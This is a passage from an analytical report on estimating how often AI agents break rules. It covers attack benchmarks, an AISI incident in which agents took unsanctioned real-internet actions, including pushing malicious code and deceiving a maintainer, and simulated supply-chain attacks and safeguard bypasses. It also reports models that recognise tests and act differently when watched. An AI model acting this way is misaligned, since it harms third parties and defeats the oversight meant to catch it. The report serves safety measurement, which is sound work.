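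The average gives the five places equal weight, though few companies would face all five kinds of attack equally often. Suppose an agent fails 15 per cent of the tasks in which the attack comes through a user's request or the agent's surroundings, and 70 per cent of those in which it comes through the agent's memory, tools or instructions. Its average is 48 per cent, but a company that lets no outsider near the last three would care mainly about the 15 per cent.

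The rate also varies with the type of service. When attacks came through the user's request, the Chinese model Doubao-Seed-1.8 broke the targeted rule in more than 40 per cent of in-store tasks and 22 per cent of travel tasks. The simulated user, which is also part of the environment, is another language model. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the food-delivery tests with a different model as the user, the ranking of the agents changed only slightly.

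These rates are higher than they would be in ordinary work because every task contains an attack. But they leave out any other rules the agent broke along the way, which makes them lower than if they counted every violation.

### When the test covers a single decision

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) test a model on a single step rather than a complete run. They cut off a recorded run at a point where a risky decision is due and ask the model for its next thought and action. A panel of language models decides by majority vote whether that action is safe. The researchers altered 157 recorded runs to get 1,249 test items, on which they tested 20 models. For example, in one recorded run the user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight while video-editing software is running, and in the altered version an intensive-care monitor depends on the computer.

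In some items, the agent can do what the user asked without causing the harm. In others it can't, so it has to warn, ask, refuse or propose something else. The difference had a large effect:

| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe way exists | Unsafe actions when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial models ("frontier") | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| General open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

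An agent that refused everything would get a perfect safety score on both kinds of item, just as an idle agent would comply with every rule in Risky-Bench. Shang and colleagues therefore also record the kind of action the model chose. The frontier models rarely refused when there was a safe way to do the task, so their low violation rates on those items did not come from blanket refusal.

Human oversight also mattered. When the researchers removed the chance for anyone to review an action before it took effect, 52.3 per cent of the previously safe cases became unsafe. This figure doesn't count cases that went from unsafe to safe. It also includes some cases that would have become unsafe on a second try without this change, because a model's answers vary.

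The 1,249 items also provide less information than 1,249 independent items would, because each recorded run produced about eight of them. If outcomes for items from the same run had a correlation of 0.3, the full set would be about as informative as 400 independent items.

An unsafe-action rate from this test resembles the running score that Kaptein and colleagues want a monitor to compute before each step. To turn the rate into a violation probability, we also need to know how often the agent reaches a risky decision. If the invoice agent faces such a decision in 2 per cent of its runs and then acts unsafely 30 per cent of the time, these decisions cause violations in 0.6 per cent of runs. If it faces such a decision in 50 per cent of its runs, they cause violations in 15 per cent. The recorded histories came from earlier agents, so the test can't show whether the new models would have got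 into those situations themselves.

### When customers make ordinary requests

The tests by Rabanser and colleagues are closer to ordinary work. In their customer-service tasks, 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 handled airline customers' requests to change bookings, cancel flights or get refunds. The tasks included no deliberate attacks and gave the agents no performance target that conflicted with the rules. A language model checked each run for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and attempts to get round the airline's policy.

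The most recent models had much lower violation rates than the older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. These are often arithmetic errors, which would count as mistakes rather than violations on the scale used by Li and colleagues. The researchers also report the average number of violations per run. In that average, as in Faroldi's "probability-weighted sum", a run with two violations counts twice.

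However, the test has only 26 tasks. The original collection had 50 airline tasks, but the researchers removed 24 that contained errors, such as a wrong answer key. Almost every agent's safety score was better on the remaining 26, so some of the apparent violations in the full set were probably due to faults in the test.

A model that runs each task five times completes 130 runs. If none contained a violation, the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate would be 2.3 per cent, assuming the runs were independent. The bound would be 11 per cent, or about one customer in nine, if the model always did the same thing on the same task.

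### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked agents to break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

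Ten runs out of 122 is a rate of 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 15 per cent if the runs were independent. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and actions. The public doesn't get the models in that form, so this is not a rate for products on the market.

The overall rate describes none of the seven models. The published counts imply very different rates:

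| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

But the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. According to AISI, most of the 19 actions arose from one sustained line of activity, so the uncertainty is larger than the intervals show. A repeat of the test could give a very different rate, depending on whether an early agent again left something for the others to use. Runs could also last much longer than those in the benchmarks. A timeline of the most serious case, reproduced in Willison (2026), covers more than 34 hours. It comes from AISI's technical report, which the AI Incident Database's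 *Incident 1633* identifies as INC-2026-07-28-01.

It is also debatable which requirement the agents broke. The instructions identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several off-limits systems, according to OpenAI, but nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet. Even so, a requirement not to deceive strangers would hardly depend on whether the prompt mentioned it. Willison finds the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. This explains only part of the conduct, since AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

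This count may also exaggerate the rate, because the 122 runs come from an evaluation that AISI examined after something had gone wrong in it. AISI had not planned to measure unsanctioned actions. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system, stopped every run within an hour, and then searched the records. AISI is now auditing its earlier evaluations, and if it finds few such actions there, the rate over all its tests will be lower.

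### Two tests that rank the same models differently

AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation where even the software maintainers were artificial. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were again off. If both models had the same number of runs, these percentages require at least 48 runs each. With exactly 48, the 95 per cent intervals would be about 17 to 44 per cent for Astra and 1 to 17 per cent for Sol.

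In another simulation, the two models ranked in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software-security company Socket, reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 simulated tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra used a service's login details to read private messages. In another, it bypassed a safeguard on a simulated live system. OpenAI likewise says Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings.

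Both results can be true. The first test gave the agents a hacking task with the filters off, while the flagged cases in the second involved workplace systems such as messages, databases and scheduled jobs. The first also counted completed attacks, so a more capable model may score higher because more of its attempts succeed. Changing the environment was enough to reverse the ranking. Socket similarly concludes that the favourable results don't establish that Astra will respect its limits everywhere.

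Astra's 34 flags amount to about one per 1,600 tasks, or 0.06 per cent, which is far below every other nonzero rate in these studies. The share of tasks flagged is even lower if some tasks produced several flags. Even if every flag was a false alarm, the monitor had much better specificity than any of the general-purpose judges in HINTBench. But the number of flags doesn't show how many violations the monitor missed.

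### Why these figures can't be ranked

Agents in the same study face the same tasks and judges, so their rates can be compared if the intervals are narrow enough to tell them apart. The conditions, the length of the run and the definition of a violation differ between studies, so a model with a rate of 7 per cent in one row of this table may be more dangerous than a model with a rate of 40 per cent in a row from another study.

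| Test | Rate | Condition in every run | Length covered | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, revised edition | 0–63% | The rules conflict with a performance target | Up to 50 steps | Misconduct that judges consider intentional |
| Zheng and colleagues | 25–60% | Someone attacks the agent | One task | Breaking the one rule that the attack targets |
| Shang and colleagues, frontier models | 5–7% with a safe way, 27–40% without | A recorded run has reached a risky decision | One action | An action that causes or fails to prevent the harm |
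| Rabanser and colleagues, customer service | Markedly lower in recent models | A customer makes a request | One conversation | Breaking any of four constraints, even by mistake |
| AISI, July 2026 | 8% overall, 21% for Mythos 5 | Hacking task, open internet, filters off | One run, in one case over 34 hours | Action on the real internet outside the test |
| AISI's simulation, September 2026 | 29% for Astra, 6% for Sol | Simulated targets, filters off | One run | A completed attack outside the assignment |
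| Simulated tasks reported by Socket | 0.06 flags per 100 tasks for Astra | A simulated task | One task | A flag of severity three or higher |

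## Does a rate measured in tests hold in deployment?

A record of 2,995 test runs without a violation supports a limit of 0.1 per cent on the invoice agent's violation probability, but only for the agent and environment that the company tested. In deployment, the agent will encounter other suppliers and other wording, and it may run on an updated model, so its trajectories may follow a different distribution. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on planning safe movement among other moving agents, calls such a difference a distribution shift and warns that a safety guarantee for one distribution may not hold for the other.

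### How far a shift can move the rate

The total variation distance is one measure of the size of a shift. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of trajectories. The trajectories that break a requirement are such a set, so if d is the distance between test and deployment:

V(deployment) ≤ V(test) + d

*Learning When to Stop* (2026), which studies policies learned from an expert's example, uses the same reasoning to extend a probability from a training environment to a new one. The requirements and the horizon must be the same in both environments, as in any comparison of violation probabilities.

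If the tested rate is 0.1 per cent and the distance is 2 per cent, the company can guarantee only that the rate in deployment is at most 2.1 per cent, 21 times the tested rate. More testing would hardly help, because even an unlimited number of clean runs would leave a bound of 2 per cent.

The true rate is usually lower than this worst case. Suppose 98 per cent of real invoices are like the tested ones, and the other 2 per cent are credit notes, which the test never included. If the agent breaks a requirement on 5 per cent of credit notes, its overall rate is about 0.2 per cent. The overall rate reaches the worst case of 2.1 per cent only if the agent breaks a requirement on every credit note.

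When only the mix of tested tasks changes, reweighting gives a much better answer than the inequality. In the earlier example of stratified sampling, invoices with a changed bank account rose from 2 to 10 per cent of the work. The distance is therefore 8 per cent, and the inequality would allow a rate of up to about 8.5 per cent, whereas reweighting gave 1.3 per cent. But reweighting assumes that the agent behaves the same way on each type of invoice as it did in the test.

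Small differences at each step can add up to a large distance over a run. If the probabilities differ by up to 0.1 per cent at every step, the distance over 200 steps can reach 18 per cent. Engineers can sometimes limit this distance. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses how closely a low-level controller follows its commands to bound the mismatch at each step, and from that derives a bound on the probability of a violation over a whole run. The derivation needs a mathematical model of the machine, and the invoice company has no such model of its suppliers.

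The company also can't easily measure the distance from its records. Almost every trajectory is unique, so two samples might have none in common even if they came from the same distribution. Records of human clerks at work wouldn't be enough either. *Learning When to Stop* adds another term to its bound when the distance comes from an expert's runs, because the learned policy's actions can lead to situations that the expert would have avoided. The inequality is therefore more useful as a warning about very low tested rates than as a way to calculate the deployed rate.

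### What makes deployment differ from the test

A rate measured in tests can change in deployment, most obviously because the tasks and users are new, but other causes may matter more. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the last response in real ChatGPT conversations with one written by a new model. They used the results to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, then compared the forecasts with real use. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for a behaviour that occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times higher.

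Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment, such as unrealistic tool responses. With a perfect environment, the change in conversations would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that the invoice company should worry at least as much about its imitation bank and mailbox as about its choice of invoices. The evidence is indirect, however, because the forecasts covered single chat responses and excluded traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from customers who build their own products on the models.

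Attackers deliberately shift the agent's inputs away from those it was tested on. An email that tricks the agent may be so unusual that it would never appear in a random sample of invoices, but a fraudster who finds it can send it every day. Suppose one invoice in 200 comes from an attacker, and the agent breaks a requirement on 40 per cent of those. This adds 0.2 percentage points, raising a tested rate of 0.1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. If the company blocks that email, the fraudster will look for another, so any measured distance between test and deployment inputs soon goes out of date.

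Other agents can also react to the one under test. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers a controller, such as a self-driving car's, that adds a safety margin based on how others have moved in the past. The others respond to the more cautious driving, so the data used to set the margin goes out of date. The paper calls this an endogenous shift and looks for a margin at which behaviour stabilises.

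When agents share work, testing each one alone can overestimate or underestimate the risk. In *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one agent started a task and a second continued it in the same workspace. The second agent broke the policy in 17.8 per cent of runs when it started from a clean workspace, but in only 11.5 per cent when it took over from the first. However, both agents broke the policy in the same relay four times as often as their separate rates would predict if they were independent.

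An agent can also change its own environment. The measure already counts the effects of such changes within a run, but some effects last after the run ends. In the earlier example, the invoice agent broke the approval requirement far more often for the one supplier in ten who pressed for payment, and its overall rate was 5.1 per cent. If suppliers learn that pressing works and three in ten do it, the rate rises to 14.6 per cent, even though the model and its instructions haven't changed.

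Finally, the model itself may change, sometimes under the same product name. A developer who controls the training can limit how much it changes. *PACT* (2026), a method for training robots to handle objects safely, bounds the average total variation distance between the old and new policies' choices. That average covers the situations the old policy encountered, so it gives little assurance about situations that only the new one reaches. A company that buys access to a commercial model usually has no such bound.

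### Agents that recognise a test

The company could copy its real invoices exactly and still get a misleading rate if the agent recognises that it is in a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as hiding or misreporting something. Covert actions became rarer, but the models also became more aware of being tested. By altering the models' written reasoning, the researchers found that thoughts about being evaluated lowered the rate of covert actions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) points out that part of the measured improvement may come from the models recognising the test.

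Newer results show that recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from anonymised Codex records. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and in 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

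Success depended heavily on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 23 per cent when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, where ignoring the text would be right. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

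An experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 found an effect in the opposite direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment that gave it an incentive to take an illegitimate shortcut. The model took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with the statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

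Models seem to be recognising tests more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the model's automated audit transcripts, internal signals linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic judged the effects on behaviour to be modest for the older Opus 4.8.

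Suppose the invoice agent breaks a requirement in 0.1 per cent of the runs it believes are tests and in 5 per cent of the others. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 10 per cent of real runs for tests, the measured rate is 1.1 per cent and the deployed rate is 4.5 per cent. An assessor who knew which tests the agent had recognised could treat them as a separate group and reweight, as with types of invoice. But the agent's written reasoning doesn't reliably show which tests it recognised. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that learning about evaluations in training can make models behave more safely in tests without mentioning a test. It also cites a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing such mentions had little effect on the models' answers.

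The effects of test recognition differ in size and direction between models, so no standard correction is available, and making tests harder to recognise is the better remedy. Using real material helps. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports internal signs of recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from a standard coding benchmark but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. Williams and colleagues found that their simulated conversations produced about as much recognition as real use. However, according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that stronger models more easily detect inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, so tests that seem realistic now may become easier to recognise as models improve.

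### What existing logs can establish about a change

A company that has deployed an agent has records of its runs with real users and tasks. Zhao and colleagues ask what the company can establish from these records about a change to the agent before making it.

Suppose a monitoring model gives each action of the invoice agent a risk score from 0 to 1. So far, every action has gone ahead. The company now wants a gate that blocks actions scoring above 0.94. It can replay each logged run by applying the new rule to the recorded scores, up to the first step where the rule would have acted differently. Each run then falls into one of three cases:

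- Agreeing: no score exceeds 0.94, so the gate changes nothing and the logged outcome stands.
- Stopped: the gate ends the run at the first action above 0.94. The old log contains no stopped runs, so the company has to declare how it will count them. Zhao and colleagues count each as a failed task, keep any violation that came before the stop, and add none after it.
- Continued: the gate refuses the action but lets the agent try something else. The log cannot show what the agent would do next, because nothing ever refused it before.

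The violation probability after the change is the sum of three parts:

V(after) = P(agreeing and violation) + P(stopped and violation before the stop) + P(continued and violation)

The company can get the agreeing and stopped parts from a log that is detailed enough. For the continued runs, it can calculate a range whose low end assumes that none of the unknown endings contains a violation and whose high end assumes that all of them do. To narrow the range, it can restore the environment's saved state at the blocked action and let the agent continue from there.

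Zhao and colleagues tried this with an agent that carried out command-line tasks in an isolated environment. They counted any executed breach of a written policy as harm, so their harm rate is the probability of a violation per run. They used one log of 7,200 runs to assess two gates that let the agent try again after a refusal. A gate would pass if, at 95 per cent confidence, violations occurred in at most 25 per cent of runs and the agent completed at least 37 per cent of tasks.

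| | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate blocks something | 14% | 41% |
| Violation probability from the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Violation probability with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Violation probability in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision with reruns and in live runs | Reject | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate, because both ranges include 25 per cent. Rerunning only the blocked runs led to the same decisions as live testing. With the log already available, this took half as many calls to the agent as the smallest live test that would reach both decisions reliably. The researchers worked out the size of that live test afterwards, so a company planning one in advance might need more or fewer runs.

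The lenient gate had a live rate of 28.8 per cent, but a shortcut that treats every refusal as if it ended the run gives an estimate of 24.5 per cent. The company would have approved the gate if it had relied on that estimate.

The accuracy of the reruns depends on how well the state is restored. If the agent's continuations from the restored state differ from live ones by a total variation distance of γ, the estimate can be wrong by up to γ times the share of runs that are continued. For the strict gate, a γ of 2 per cent could shift the result by 0.8 percentage points, which hardly matters when the limit is 25 per cent. Restoration error matters much more when violations are rare. If a gate interrupts 10 per cent of runs, and the company wants to show that a true rate of 0.05 per cent is below a limit of 0.1 per cent, a γ of 0.5 per cent could hide the whole difference, however many reruns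 the company does.

Missing details in the log can be just as serious a problem. Suppose the log shows that supplier data leaked during a run but not when. A gate that stops the run would prevent the leak only if the leak came after the stopping point. In a test of such a gate on 300 runs, Zhao and colleagues could certify a violation rate of at most 6.4 per cent when the log recorded the timing, but at most 15.9 per cent when it did not. More runs without the timing would not resolve this uncertainty.

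Longer runs also make the violation probability harder to determine from the log when a gate allows the agent another attempt. As runs grew to as many as 40 steps, the share of runs that such a gate left untouched fell from 77 to 57 per cent. Based on the log alone, the violation probability could then be anywhere between 4 and 47 per cent.

Replaying logged runs is of little use when the model changes. The old model reproduced all 99 logged runs when given the same inputs and random seeds, but a new model reproduced none. The company would need new runs from the beginning.

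The method also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent does not anticipate the gate. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the gate in its instructions, the gate had to stop more runs than predicted from the old log. They tested only models from one open-weight family, in two simulated settings, and the agents were not trying to evade oversight. The company also can't rely on a log of last month's suppliers to protect it against new fraudsters.

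### Agents too general to test

All of these methods need a stable set of tasks to sample from, so Faroldi reserves his measure for "sufficiently closed" contexts and excludes truly general agents. For such an agent, nobody can put a useful limit on the inequality's distance term, which compares the test with everything the agent may encounter.

Faroldi's claim is too strong for frequent kinds of misbehaviour. ChatGPT is about as general as current products get, yet the forecasts by Williams and colleagues were usually within a factor of five of the real rates. Where a rate changed by at least half, their method predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests made from difficult past prompts. Overall, though, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. OpenAI also notes that the simulation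 represents only risks above a certain frequency in current traffic. Faroldi's claim is more convincing for rare violations and for long runs that involve tools.

One reply to Faroldi is to narrow the deployment. The invoice company could send every credit note and unfamiliar type of document to a clerk, so that the agent handles only the kinds of work it was tested on. *Learning When to Stop* does something similar by adding checks that halt a learned policy. But the agent then stops more often as conditions change, and if the checks make mistakes, some unfamiliar cases will get through. Narrowing also doesn't stop attackers from writing new emails or a supplier from changing its models. For a general assistant, it removes the breadth that makes the product valuable. Faroldi himself gives regulators a choice between restricting agents to contexts that someone can assess and finding another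 way to govern them.

Another reply is to keep estimating the rate from monitored use. This doesn't remove the inequality, but it can make the distance smaller, because this month's work probably resembles last month's more than it resembles a test from a year ago. At 2,000 invoices a month, a month with no violations supports an upper bound of 0.15 per cent on the rate, provided every run is checked correctly. But the evidence arrives late. If an update raises the rate to 1 per cent, the company should expect about 20 violations by the end of the month, which may be tolerable if they are late replies but perhaps not if they are leaks.

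CENTRY, a monitoring system proposed by Banerjee and Raju, is meant to react sooner. It predicts the next exchange between an AI system and its surroundings, measures how surprising the actual exchange is, and updates its risk estimate. It can then restrict the AI system's data, hardware or model. A sudden run of strange invoices could raise CENTRY's risk estimate before the agent has broken any rule.

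However, CENTRY assumes that the monitor sees everything the system receives and does, and that the underlying risks change slowly. An overnight model update may violate the second assumption. Banerjee and Raju also say that keeping risks within set limits requires "calibrated violation-probability estimates", so the company would first have to solve much of the estimation problem that CENTRY is supposed to help with.

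Prediction-powered risk monitoring combines many automatic labels with a small number of true ones. It calculates a lower bound on the current risk and limits the chance of a false alarm. This bound can show that an agent has become too dangerous, but not that it is safe.

For general agents, Faroldi would rely on norms addressed to the agent itself. Law governs people by setting out their duties, not by listing everything they might do wrong. It relies on people being able to understand these duties and treat them as reasons, and it holds them accountable for violations. Faroldi thinks law can govern sufficiently general agents in the same way if developers design them to respond to reasons, and he cites a proposal called Law-Following AI. He admits this is technically demanding, since developers would have to get an agent to accept a legal norm as a reason and not just as a downside to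 weigh against gains.

This approach still faces the problem of test recognition. Faroldi argues that observing behaviour can't reliably distinguish accepting a norm from merely complying with it, in agents or in people. An agent that obeys only when it thinks someone is watching would pass the same tests as one that accepts the norm. Regulators would still need evidence from real use that the agent keeps its norms, and the rate at which it breaks them is an obvious candidate. Faroldi regards norms and measurement as complementary, and would use the norms to decide which agents anyone may deploy at all.

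## What would a standards body need in order to adopt the measure?

Faroldi wants CEN, CENELEC and ISO to write protocols for measuring violation probabilities. As of late 2026, CEN and CENELEC are still finishing the standards for the AI Act's existing method, and their deadlines have already slipped twice.

### Where European standards stand

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023 and updated the request, now known as M/613, in June 2025. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The missing standards are one reason legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for listed uses, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

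CEN and CENELEC have finished one standard, EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission announced on 19 October that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Providers who follow the standard are presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The presumption doesn't cover Article 9, on risk management, where a violation probability would belong.

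The standard for Article 9, prEN 18228, is still a draft. The version for comment by national members dates from May (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The German public could comment until 11 November, according to a notice from DIN, Germany's standards body (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). The draft's scope, which DIN also publishes, requires providers to set objective criteria for accepting a risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Nannini and colleagues report that providers must also consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is, and that the European drafts don't use "agent" as a category.

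None of these provisions requires a probability over trajectories, so one provider could use that probability as its criterion while another uses a rating from "low" to "high".

Supporters of the measure will probably have to wait for the standard's second edition. CEN and CENELEC are speeding up six delayed drafts, probably including this one, by skipping the final vote if the comment stage goes well. If the vote is skipped, the committee will address comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

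A protocol from ISO would not automatically enter the European risk standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that the European committee declined to develop that standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of the "specificities of the European context". The committee does draw on international work for logging and testing. Nannini and colleagues list ISO/IEC drafts on logging AI systems, evaluating language processing, and measuring performance in tasks such as classification and recommendation. The logging draft is the most relevant to agents, because an assessor can't judge a trajectory without a record of it.

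### What American guidance counts as a violation

The US standards agency NIST runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. According to the National Law Review, the practices define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit a task or ensure human oversight. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI.

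The definition describes a class of violation. The invoice agent would probably cause an incident if it recorded a false approval to get a large payment through, and unauthorised financial transactions are among the practices' examples. But the practices set no maximum incident rate for operators, such as one per 10,000 runs. To turn the definition into a violation probability, someone would have to specify a horizon and a mix of tasks, and decide which actions are "significant".

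"Uninstructed" also excludes some violations that matter to the invoice company. If a fraudster's email tricks the agent into paying without approval, the practices treat the payment as instructed, so it isn't a control incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls this exclusion a blind spot. The payment still counts towards the violation probability. A protocol could require separate results for runs with and without an attacker, to help readers distinguish violations caused by attackers from uninstructed ones.

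The practices call for organisations to share incidents and near-misses voluntarily, but calculating how often agents overstep their limits also requires the total number of runs. By the TechRadar article's count, between July and October 2026 four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents. Its author's own tally is "most likely over 80". The total number of runs is missing in both cases.

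### What a measurement protocol must fix

Honest laboratories can get very different results for the same agent unless a protocol settles eight things in advance:

| What the protocol fixes | Why |
|---|---|
| The requirements and who sets them | A provider that writes its own list can leave out the rules its agent tends to break |
| The horizon | Rates per step, per invoice and per year can differ a thousandfold, and short runs hide late violations |
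| The operational profile | The result applies only to the mix of tasks, users and attackers that the tester sampled |
| The sampling plan, written before the first run | A tester who can extend or repeat a test after seeing the results may pass a bad agent by luck |
| The judge and its error rates | A judge that misses half of all violations halves the measured rate |
| The bound and confidence level | No violations in 30 runs is much weaker evidence than none in 3,000 |
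| The log fields | An outsider can't check a verdict if the record omits the facts behind it |
| The changes that void the result | A new model or tool can change the agent's conduct |

Some requirements restate legal duties, such as protecting personal data. A standards committee could write others for a whole trade, so that every invoice agent faces the same approval rule. Companies could add their own. The report should give separate results for the shared requirements, because buyers can compare agents only on those.

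The members of a standards committee would have considerable power over what counts as a violation. The European Ombudsman has dealt with a complaint about access to the affiliations of experts on the European AI committee and to the minutes of the working group responsible for the risk draft. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 for more transparency in the development of AI standards.

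The American practices are a useful starting point for the log. They call for tamper-resistant, time-stamped records that let an investigator reconstruct trajectories, tool calls and reasoning traces. They also recommend keeping a record of actions that a control rejected. A protocol should add to these records the agent's configuration, the account and permissions behind each action, and the judge's verdict.

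The TechRadar article recommends treating an agent's account of its own actions as a claim rather than evidence. The systems the agent acts on should keep independent logs that the agent cannot access. For the invoice agent, these logs would include the bank's list of payments and the mail server's list of messages. NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, so official guidance on logs may arrive before guidance on violation rates.

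Some changes void a result without requiring new runs. For example, if the company tightens its definition of a leak, it can judge the stored trajectories again, as long as they include the full emails and the agent's instructions stay the same.

An agent that learns in use is the hardest case. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. Nannini and colleagues argue that it is particularly difficult with agents to distinguish such a modification from adaptation that the provider anticipated. An expiry date on every result would at least limit how long a gradual change could go unnoticed.

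### A one-page report for the invoice agent

All the details and figures in this sample report are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent 4.2; model version, instructions, tools and permissions on file |
| Requirements | Answer, approval and data; set by the company and reviewed by the tester |
| Horizon | One invoice, followed until it is closed and every dispute is answered or overdue |
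| Operational profile | The 24,000 invoices received in 2026; no deliberate attacks |
| Sampling plan | 3,000 invoices drawn at random, one run each in a fresh environment; plan deposited on 1 March 2027, before testing |
| Judge | Programs for answers and approvals; a language model for leaks, with two people reading every flag |
| Judge's errors | Found 188 of 200 planted leaks, a sensitivity of 94%; no errors in 500 checks of the programs |
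| Bound | One-sided Clopper-Pearson, 95% confidence for each row |
| Log | Every action, result and refusal, with times; separate bank and mail-server logs |
| Void if | The model, instructions, tools, permissions or memory settings change, or after 1 September 2027 |

| Requirement | Violating runs | Estimate | Upper bound | Limit set in advance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 15 | 0.50% | 0.77% | 1% | Met |
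| Approval | 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.3% | Met |
| Data | 0 | 0% | 0.11% | 0.0017% | Not shown |
| At least one of the three | 18 | 0.60% | 0.95% | None | – |

The bounds in the last two rows allow for leaks that the judge missed. The judge found no leaks in 3,000 runs, so the upper bound on the rate of leaks it would catch is 0.10 per cent. Dividing by the judge's sensitivity of 0.94 gives an upper bound of 0.11 per cent on the rate of all leaks. This calculation assumes that real leaks are no harder to find than the planted ones.

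The clean record in the "Data" row is compatible with a leak rate of 0.11 per cent, which at 2,000 invoices a month would mean about two monthly leaks of supplier data. The verdict is "not shown" because the test does not establish whether the agent meets the much stricter limit.

### How to set a limit

The limits in the sample report come from the amount of harm that the company will tolerate:

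Permitted violation rate = tolerated harms per year / (tasks per year × chance that a violation causes harm)

Suppose the company tolerates one harmful leak every ten years, and one leak in four causes harm. With 24,000 invoices a year, the permitted rate is 0.1 / (24,000 × 0.25), or one leak in 60,000 invoices. If every late reply and unapproved payment counts as a harm, the limits of 1 and 0.3 per cent allow 240 late replies and 72 unapproved payments a year.

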